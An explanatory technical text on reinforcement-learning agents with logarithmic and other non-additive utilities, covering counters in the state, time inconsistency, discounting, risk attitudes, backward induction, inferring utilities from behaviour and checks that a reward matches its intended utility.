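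In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe someone who has either nothing or at least €1,000, and can take €50 for certain or gamble on €150. They expect that most people would probably gamble only if they already had the €1,000. An agent with utility ln(1 + euros) needs a 78% chance of winning to accept the gamble if it has nothing, but only 35% if it has €1,000, so it would make the same choices at any odds between the two.

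They also prove that an agent can lose utility by ignoring the past. In one problem, the best policy that depends only on the current state and time falls 0.5 short of the optimum, on a scale where utility runs from 0 to the number of steps. In a deterministic environment, however, the same policies are optimal for every increasing utility of the total reward. In the coin example, an agent choosing between a guaranteed two items and a guaranteed three takes the three, whatever its past.

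This affects anyone who tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli note that existing methods assume the agent's actions don't depend on its past, so these methods give wrong results for a risk-averse person. Their own method infers a utility curve instead, but behaviour in one environment usually fits many curves. Even if an observer knows that the collector's utility is logarithmic, seeing the collector stop at 19 items under a 1% hazard shows only that P is between about 4.88 and 5.13. Seeing it stop at 199 under a 0.1% hazard narrows this to between 4.99 and 5.01, which illustrates their finding that observing an agent in several environments helps.

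### How the time left changes the choice

Now let the agent make the same choice twice, starting with N = 2. If this were its last choice, it would take the certain items, which give 1.609 against 1.589 for the coin. With two rounds to go, it should start with the coin:

- If it takes the two certain items first, it has four. The coin is then the better last choice, and the expected utility is 1.956.
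- If it takes the coin first, it has two items or seven. With two, it should take the certain items, for a utility of 1.609. With seven, it should take the coin again, for an expected utility of 2.322. The average is 1.966.

An agent that will receive more items later can take more risk now. It can also adapt its last choice to the result of the first coin flip. With one round left, the agent prefers the coin only if it has more than three items. With two rounds left, it prefers the coin if it has at least one, and with three rounds left it prefers the coin even with none.

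The agent therefore needs to know both N and the number of rounds left. An additive agent needs neither in this example, because the coin yields 2.5 items on average, so it is always better than taking two.

### Keeping to a plan

The collector keeps to its plans as long as it remembers how many items it has. When it has 19, it still prefers to stop there, because its utility function ranks complete histories and that ranking doesn't change along the way.

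Suppose instead that the collector restarts its count after every round and values only future items. At the start it makes the same plan, to gather 19 items and stop. After one round its count is back at zero, so it plans to gather 19 more. It never stops, so it behaves just like the additive agent with the same penalty.

Restarting the count doesn't harm an agent with an additive or exponential utility, because earlier items don't change how it ranks its possible futures.

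Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016) study a general class of such problems in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*. Their agent maximises E[F(x, X)], where x is the state when it chooses and X is the final state. For the restarting collector, x is the current number of items, X is the final number, and the item part of F is ln(1 + X − x). The agent's goal changes as x changes, so a plan that was optimal at the start may not be optimal later.

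Economists use the same form to describe habits. *A regular equilibrium solves the extended HJB system* (Lindensjö, 2016) gives the example of an investor who judges final wealth by a standard that changes with current wealth. *On time-inconsistent stopping problems and mixed strategy stopping times* (2018) applies the idea to a stopping problem like the collector's, in which someone decides when to sell an asset and the standard changes with the current price.

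An agent that knows it will change its mind could bind itself to its first plan. Björk and colleagues consider an agent that can't, and treat the agent at each moment as a separate player in a game. A plan is an equilibrium if each player does best by following it, given that all later players will.

The restarting collector has such a plan, which is to stop at 19 items but continue to 181 if it goes past 19. At 19 items, gathering once more would commit it to 162 rounds, because its later selves would not stop before 181. Those rounds have an expected utility slightly below zero, so it stops. At any other point before 181, the rounds left until the next stopping point have a positive expected utility, so it gathers.

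But stopping at 100 items and then at 262 is also an equilibrium, and so is stopping immediately and then at 162. Björk and colleagues note that a problem may have several equilibria. The equilibrium conditions don't determine which one the restarting collector should choose, whereas a collector that keeps its count has a single best plan.

An agent may also change its plans because of how it discounts rewards. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that an agent whose discount weights can change with age keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if its weights at each age are a constant multiple of its original weights for the same dates. If the weights depend only on the delay before a reward, only geometric discounting, the usual γᵗ, meets this condition, a result that the economist Robert Strotz published in 1955. Weights tied to fixed dates can meet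 it in other ways. For example, an agent that ignores all rewards after step 1,000 is consistent, but one that always looks exactly 1,000 steps ahead may change its plans as new rewards come into view.

In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent counts only the current reward and the next one. It can take a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step it plans to take the 2/3 at the second, but at the second step it prefers to wait for the 3/4. It puts off the reward in the same way at every step, so it gets nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 plans to take the 3/4 at the third step and does so. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think it rarely causes serious trouble, probably because few games have such a reward structure.

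The restarting collector doesn't discount, so its weights pass this test. Geometric discounting wouldn't help either, because unless the collector keeps its count between rounds, every round will still look like its first and have a positive expected reward.

### Whether diminishing returns make an agent modest

Diminishing returns lead the collector to stop after 19 items, and they also make an agent more cautious about risk. Skalse and Abate compare $900,000 for certain with an even chance of $2,000,000. A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble, but most people would not. An agent that starts with nothing and has utility ln(1 + dollars) would also refuse, unless the prize were more than $810 billion.

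But the logarithm has no upper limit, so the collector would accept some gambles no matter how much it could keep for certain. Suppose it has 19 items and can either stop safely or take a gamble that gives it a prize with probability q and otherwise destroys it. It takes the gamble only if the prize would raise the logarithm by more than 5(1 − q)/q.

| Chance of winning | Prize needed |
|---|---|
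| 50% | About 2,950 items |
| 10% | About 7 × 10²⁰ items |
| 1% | About 2 × 10²¹⁶ items |

The collector would therefore accept a 50% risk of destruction for 3,000 items. When the chance of success is small, the prize needed to justify the gamble is so large that it may not exist. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a collector that could win at most one item per atom would refuse any gamble with less than about a 2.7% chance of success. This limit comes from the size of the world rather than the utility function, and it would be lower if the agent believed larger prizes were possible.

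An optimal agent behaves differently when its utility has a ceiling. If N items are worth 1 − exp(−0.1N) and the penalty for destruction is still 5, an agent with 19 items can gain at most another 0.15, so it would refuse any risk of destruction above 2.9%, however large the prize.

The collector's stopping point also depends on finding only one item per round. Suppose it uses its items to build better tools, so that 1 + N doubles each round. Every round then adds ln 2 = 0.693, far more than the expected penalty of 0.05, so it never stops. The hazard is certain to destroy it eventually, but never stopping has an expected utility of 64.3, the highest of any policy. Any constant growth in 1 + N above about 5.1% per round has the same effect, despite the diminishing returns from each additional item.

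### Reasons to survive without a penalty

An agent can value survival without a penalty for death if it has something left to gain. For example, the agent in the perilous environment of Wyeth and Hutter chose the safe action without any such penalty. The basic collector values survival only because of the penalty. With P = 0 it never stops, because stopping ends its gains just as destruction does, so survival is worth nothing extra to it.

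A logarithmic agent can have the same reason. Suppose there is no penalty, and the agent has no items and 20 rounds left. It can safely gather one item per round, for a final utility of ln 21 = 3.045. In the first round only, it can instead take a shortcut that yields three items but has a 50% chance of destroying the agent. The shortcut leaves it with ln 4 = 1.386 if it is destroyed and ln 23 = 3.135 if it survives, for an average of 2.261, so it should refuse. It should accept the same shortcut in the last round, when it would have no later gains to lose.

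With k safe rounds left, destruction costs this agent

ln((N + 1 + k)/(N + 1))

When k = 19, a logarithmic agent without a penalty loses 3.00 in utility by dying with no items and 0.17 by dying with 100. An additive agent would lose 19 in either case. The logarithmic agent therefore gives less weight to survival as it collects more items, even with the same number of rounds left. A penalty of 5 for dying adds the same amount to the loss however many items the agent has.

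Two additive agents from *Applications. Markov Models* and the burglar problem show how much an agent's future after a loss can affect when it should stop, even when the immediate loss is the same. Both find one item per round on average, lose 0.05 per round for the time they spend, and have a 1% chance each round of losing everything they have collected. Such a loss ends the burglar's career, so he should retire at 94 items. The other agent can start again from nothing, so it should continue until it has about 299 if the size of its finds follows an exponential distribution.

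## Computing and checking a policy

The basic collector's stopping point came from comparing the gain from one more item with the expected penalty, but more complicated choices need a general method. Once the state includes the count, the problem is an ordinary MDP. Backward induction solves it exactly if the agent knows the transition probabilities and the number of rounds is limited.

### Backward induction

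The method starts at the end of the episode and works back to the beginning.

1. For each number of rounds left, list every augmented state, meaning every possible pair of an original state and a count.
2. Give each state with no rounds left the utility of a history that ends there.
3. Move to the states with one round left. For each action, average the values of the states that it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
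4. Store the best action and its average, which becomes the value of the state.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for two rounds left, then three, and so on back to the start.

The method also works with increment rewards. The final values are then 0, and step 3 adds the reward for each transition. The best actions are the same.

Suppose an agent starts with no items. In each of two rounds, it either takes three items for certain or flips a fair coin for eight items or none. There is no danger, and its utility is ln(1+N), where N is the number of items it has. After the first round it has zero, three or eight items.

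| Rounds left | Items | Three for certain | Coin flip | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.099 | Three |
| 1 | 3 | 1.946 | 1.936 | Three |
| 1 | 8 | 2.485 | 2.515 | Coin |
| 2 | 0 | 1.946 | 1.951 | Coin |

The last row uses the values from the rows above it. Taking three items leads to the state with three items, which is worth 1.946. Tossing the coin leads to zero or eight items, which are worth 1.386 and 2.515, for an average of 1.951. The agent should therefore toss the coin first, then toss again if it wins and take three items if it loses. An agent that observed the round but not its item count could get at most 1.946, by taking three items both times.

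The collector has no fixed number of rounds, but we can cut its table off at 100 items and make it stop there. It already prefers to stop at 19, so this cutoff doesn't change its policy, though a cutoff at 10 would.

### How large the table gets

Adding a total to the state multiplies the number of states by the number of possible totals. The computation stays manageable when the agent counts whole items. For example, with 20 rounds and at most eight items per round, there are at most 161 totals.

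Weights are harder to handle because, as Lazzati and Metelli note, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. For example, if the agent may take or leave each of 20 finds, and each find weighs twice as much as the one before, every selection has a different total weight, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible totals. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this growth with a method that Wu and Xu published in 2023, which rounds every reward to a multiple of a small step δ. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and there are H rounds, about H/δ totals remain.

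The rounding error is easy to bound for the logarithm. Rounding each reward to the nearest multiple of δ changes it by at most δ/2, so the total changes by at most Hδ/2. The slope of ln(1+x) is at most 1 for positive x, so the utility of any history also changes by at most Hδ/2. The best policy for the rounded problem therefore falls short of the true best by at most Hδ. Setting δ to 0.0005 keeps this loss to at most 0.01 over 20 rounds and gives about 40,000 totals.

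The agent can use fewer values by storing z = ln(1 + total) and rounding z to a multiple of δ after every find. An error in z never grows, because each later find shrinks it. The bound is again Hδ, but z only ranges from 0 to ln 21 ≈ 3.04, so about 6,100 values are enough.

Some utilities make the exact problem hard even in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent can take or leave each item it finds, and its utility is minus the distance between the total weight of the items it takes and a target. To act optimally, it must work out whether any selection hits the target exactly, which is the NP-hard subset sum problem. This argument relies on a utility that falls once the total passes the target, so it doesn't apply to the logarithm. An agent with logarithmic utility in a deterministic environment only has to maximise the total.

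If the table is too large even after rounding, a neural network can estimate action values from the original state and the total. If every estimate is within e of the true value, choosing the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2e per round, or 2eH over an episode. The loss is often much smaller, because a mistake is most likely when two actions are almost equally good. For example, an error of 0.01 in the difference between gathering and stopping could make the collector stop with anywhere from 17 to 24 items, but the expected loss would be no more than about 0.02.

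### Utilities that need no counter

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which goals backward induction can optimise exactly on the original states. They considered goals that depend only on the distribution of the total reward. Their version of the method has as much information about future reward as possible, because it stores the whole distribution for each state instead of just an average.

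A goal must have two properties for this to work in every MDP. The first is a form of independence, like the condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The second is that adding the same constant to every possible total must not reverse a preference between two distributions. Independence and continuity together imply that the goal is an expected utility, and the second property then leaves only linear and exponential utilities.

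The theorem assumes a fixed number of rounds, no discounting, and a goal that changes only slightly when the distribution changes slightly. It also requires the method to work in every environment, so an agent with logarithmic utility may not need a counter in a particular one. With discounting, even the exponential utility no longer works on the original states alone, as in the earlier example where the stakes shrank over time.

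Storing the whole distribution of future reward doesn't help a logarithmic agent, because the missing information is about the past. An exponential agent doesn't need that information. In the example above, an agent with utility 1 − exp(−0.1N) always tosses the coin, because tossing has an expected utility of 0.275, compared with 0.259 for taking the three items. With 0.2 in place of 0.1, it always takes the three items.

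However, a fixed penalty for destruction makes the counter necessary again. Suppose the utility is 1 − exp(−0.1N) − 5D. Each item collected multiplies the value of later items by 0.905 but leaves the penalty at 5. A single discount can't shrink one and leave the other unchanged, so the agent needs its count to weigh the next item against the danger. A designer could remove the counter by treating destruction as the loss of m items, with utility 1 − exp(−0.1(N − mD)). But the choice between gathering and stopping would then be the same at every count, so the agent would either stop at once or never stop. With a 1% hazard, it never stops if m = 20 and stops at once if m = 50, and neither policy resembles the collector's. A linear utility, N − 5D, also needs no counter, and at the same hazard the agent never stops.

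Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. Backward induction can compute the variance of the total, for example, by tracking the average of the total and the average of its square together. For other utilities, Marthe and colleagues approximate the distribution of the total by K equally likely values. The error in the expected utility is then at most

L · H² · R / (2K)

where L is the steepest slope of the utility and R is the range of a single reward. For ln(1+x) with 20 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 200/K, so 20,000 values guarantee an error below 0.01. They tested the underlying bound on distributions in a chain of 70 steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1 at equal odds, using K = 1,000. The bound was about twice the actual error. They did not test a logarithmic utility.

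The λ representation, which Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, also represents diminishing returns without a counter. Each repeat visit to a place multiplies its reward by a constant λ, so successive rewards are 1, λ, λ² and so on. For a single place, this is the exponential utility again, so it can't reproduce the collector's logarithm. The λ representation gives the value of a fixed policy, but an agent choosing between two places still needs to know how depleted each one is.

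### Learning the policy from experience

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn the policy by trial and error, which can be hard even when the utility needs no counter. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives two algorithms for exponential utility, with bounds on how much the agent loses while it learns. These bounds grow exponentially with the number of rounds and with how strongly the agent seeks or avoids risk.

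For a logarithmic agent, the increment reward turns the task into ordinary reinforcement learning. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* uses the same general approach and leaves the choice of learning algorithm open. The paper reports improvements on classical control, portfolio optimisation and discrete optimisation problems. It doesn't test a logarithmic utility, but it suggests the geometric mean for maximising average growth.

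Maximising the expected geometric mean is close to maximising expected logarithmic wealth, but not identical. The earlier gambler, who has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet, maximises expected logarithmic wealth by staking 20% of his wealth each time. To maximise the expected geometric mean of his growth factors, he should stake about 38% if there are two bets and 22% if there are ten. The stakes differ because the geometric mean over n bets is the nth root of the total growth, which is a less risk-averse utility than the logarithm when n is small.

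Ávila Pires and colleagues instead have the agent learn the whole distribution of future reward and observe its stock, the running total of reward so far. They prove that backward induction with such distributions can optimise any expected utility when the number of rounds is limited and there is no discounting. Stock can be a list of totals, including both N and D, so the result covers the collector if the collector has a time limit.

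With γ below 1, their guarantee requires the utility function f to satisfy

f(γx) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(0)

for one constant α and every x. The function ln(1+x) fails. With γ = 0.5, α would have to be 0.585 at x = 1 and 0.661 at x = 3. Starting the stock at 1 and using ln x instead makes the discount harmless, as we saw earlier, but the lemma doesn't formally cover this because ln 0 is undefined.

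They also prove that an expected utility that meets their conditions can be turned into an ordinary reward on the state with stock, which is the increment reward when γ = 1. A designer who has already settled on the collector's utility therefore doesn't need to learn distributions. Distributions are more useful when the utility may change, because the designer can use a policy's distribution to evaluate that policy under a different utility without running it again.

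DηN, built to test the idea, adds stock to the inputs of an existing deep learning algorithm. In the first test, the agent moved around a four-by-four grid where one square gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1. The agent had to obtain a requested return, and its utility was minus the distance between its actual return and the requested one. Over 30 training runs, with γ = 0.997, its average return was within 0.15 of every requested value from −8 to 7.

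A harder test used the video game Pong, with 12 training runs and episodes of 25 seconds. For requests from −4 to 2, the agent's average return was within 0.23 of the request, and the average error of individual episodes was at most 0.29. When asked for 4, it reached only 2.26. Both tests compared requested and actual returns, so they show that the agent can control its return but not that it learns better than other methods. Neither test used a logarithmic utility.

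In a third test, the agent had to finish quickly while keeping a second total above a minimum, and the utility included a penalty of 50 times any shortfall. When the minimum was 0, the best route took five steps and the agent took 5.9 on average. When the experimenters raised the multiplier to 500, the agent's average rose to 12.1 steps, although the change should have made little difference to the best behaviour. The experimenters think a large multiplier amplifies small errors in the agent's estimates and makes the agent too cautious. The collector's penalty could have a similar effect, since it is about 100 times as large as the gain from the twentieth item.

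The Pong agent succeeded only with a technique called stock editing. Before each training update, the program recalculated the stock at every step of recorded stretches of play as if it had started at a different value. This is valid because the stock doesn't affect how the game responds. The same method works for the collector. If it gathers an item safely with three items in hand, the program can also record that it gathered one safely with 40, for a reward of ln(42/41). A single round then provides experience for every count. This largely answers the objection that a state with memory recurs too rarely to learn from.

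Researchers are still working out how much data such methods need. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) address this for other measures of risk. Results for optimised certainty equivalents don't automatically apply to the collector, because the two measures respond differently when every possible return rises by 1. An optimised certainty equivalent also rises by 1, whereas the collector's utility rises by 0.693 if the collector has no items and by 0.095 if it has nine.

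### Inferring the utility from behaviour

The reverse problem is to infer an agent's utility from its behavior. Lazzati and Metelli assume the observer already knows what the agent is accumulating, such as euros or items, and wants to find the curve that turns the total into utility. Their curves depend only on this total, so they don't directly cover the collector's separate penalty for destruction.

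As we saw with the collector's stopping point, several utilities can explain the same behaviour in one environment, and they may disagree in another. Suppose an agent with no items takes three for certain rather than flipping a fair coin for eight or none. Both ln(1+N) and 1 − exp(−0.2N) explain this choice. But if the agent already had eight items, it would flip the coin under the first utility and take the three under the second. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when the transition probabilities or the rewards change, two utilities that fit all the behaviour in the original environment can have no optimal policy in common in the new one.

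This ambiguity also affects imitation. In one case, a policy is almost optimal for one of the candidate utilities but loses at least 1 in expected utility under another, on a scale from 0 to the number of rounds.

If the observer knows every deterministic optimal policy for every possible choice of transitions and rewards, only one utility fits, once the values at the two ends of the scale are fixed. This result requires at least three states, two actions and two rounds. Behaviour could therefore determine the utility in principle, but no observer could collect that much data.

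For finite data, one algorithm tests whether a proposed utility fits, and another searches for a utility that does. To test one utility in one environment to within an error ε, the first algorithm needs on the order of H²/ε² recorded episodes and S·A·H⁴/ε² samples of the environment's transitions, ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the number of rounds, S the number of states, and A the number of actions. Doubling the number of rounds multiplies the number of transition samples needed by about 16.

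They also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a small decision problem with five rounds and monetary rewards. The participants knew all the probabilities and stated a choice for each combination of state, round and money already earned. Ten let the money already earned affect at least some of their choices. This supports including past reward in a model of human behaviour, but the sample was small and unrepresentative, and the participants described their choices instead of playing for the money. The result also doesn't show that their utilities were logarithmic, since many other utility curves produce the same kind of dependence.

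### Checking a finished system

A program can run without errors and still maximise the wrong utility. Four checks catch most of the mistakes described so far.

The first check replays complete histories. For each one, it adds up the rewards exactly as the learning algorithm does, including the discount, and compares the sum with the stated utility. The difference must be the same for every history. Separate code should compute the utility from the raw record of events, because code that reads the program's own counter will copy any mistake in it. This check detects rewards based on the level of utility instead of its change, missing or extra counter resets, and bonuses for each step of survival.

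The check also detects off-by-one errors. If the program updates the counter before it calculates the reward, the reward for the first item is ln(3/2) instead of ln 2, and the total for three items is 0.916 instead of 1.386. The test histories should include an immediate stop, a death, an episode cut off by a time limit, and two episodes in a row. Some should be long, because discounting errors are easy to miss in short histories. With γ = 0.99, the discounted increments for three items add up to 1.377, which is close to the correct 1.386.

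The next test varies when destruction occurs. It compares pairs of histories with the same number of items, one ending in destruction and the other in a safe stop at the same step. The difference in return should be 5 whether the episode ends in round 1, 10 or 100. If it shrinks to 1.85 by round 100, the program is discounting the penalty at γ = 0.99. If it is more than 5, the program may be applying the penalty again at each step in the destroyed state, and if it is 0, the episode may be ending before the program records the final reward. Repeated penalties show up only if the program runs for several steps after destruction.

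The third check is to train the agent once with the counter visible and once with it hidden. For the collector, the best policy with the counter has an expected utility of 1.987, while the random policy from earlier, which can't see the counter, gets 1.39. If both versions perform equally badly, the counter may not be reaching the policy, and if they perform equally well, another input may be revealing the count. In the basic collector, for instance, the round number is enough to work out N.

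Two quicker tests can locate the fault. Donnelly and colleagues point out that rewards can look random to an agent that can't see the memory they depend on, so the first test is to search the records for identical inputs and actions that led to the same next input but earned different rewards. The second is to give the trained policy the same active state with different counts. The policy should gather at 18 items and stop at 19, or very close to that if it uses a neural network.

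The final step is to report the mean utility of test episodes instead of the mean return. A training curve shows only whether the agent is getting more of the programmed reward. If an agent receives ln(1+N) after every round, its return will rise as it learns to gather until it is destroyed, but its mean utility will fall to about −0.91. Reporting mean utility detects a mismatch between reward and utility that affects the learned policy, even if replaying histories did not reveal it.

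The program must calculate the utility of each episode before averaging. Gathering until destruction yields 100 items on average, and putting that average into the formula gives ln 101 − 5 = −0.38, which is higher than the policy's true expected utility. Under the best policy, the collector's utility has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the mean of 1,000 test episodes has a standard error of about 0.07. This is precise enough to detect an agent that never stops, but not to distinguish stopping at 19 items from stopping at 25, because their expected utilities differ by only 0.03. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 50,000 episodes. For a problem this small, calculating the expected utility exactly from the table is easier.
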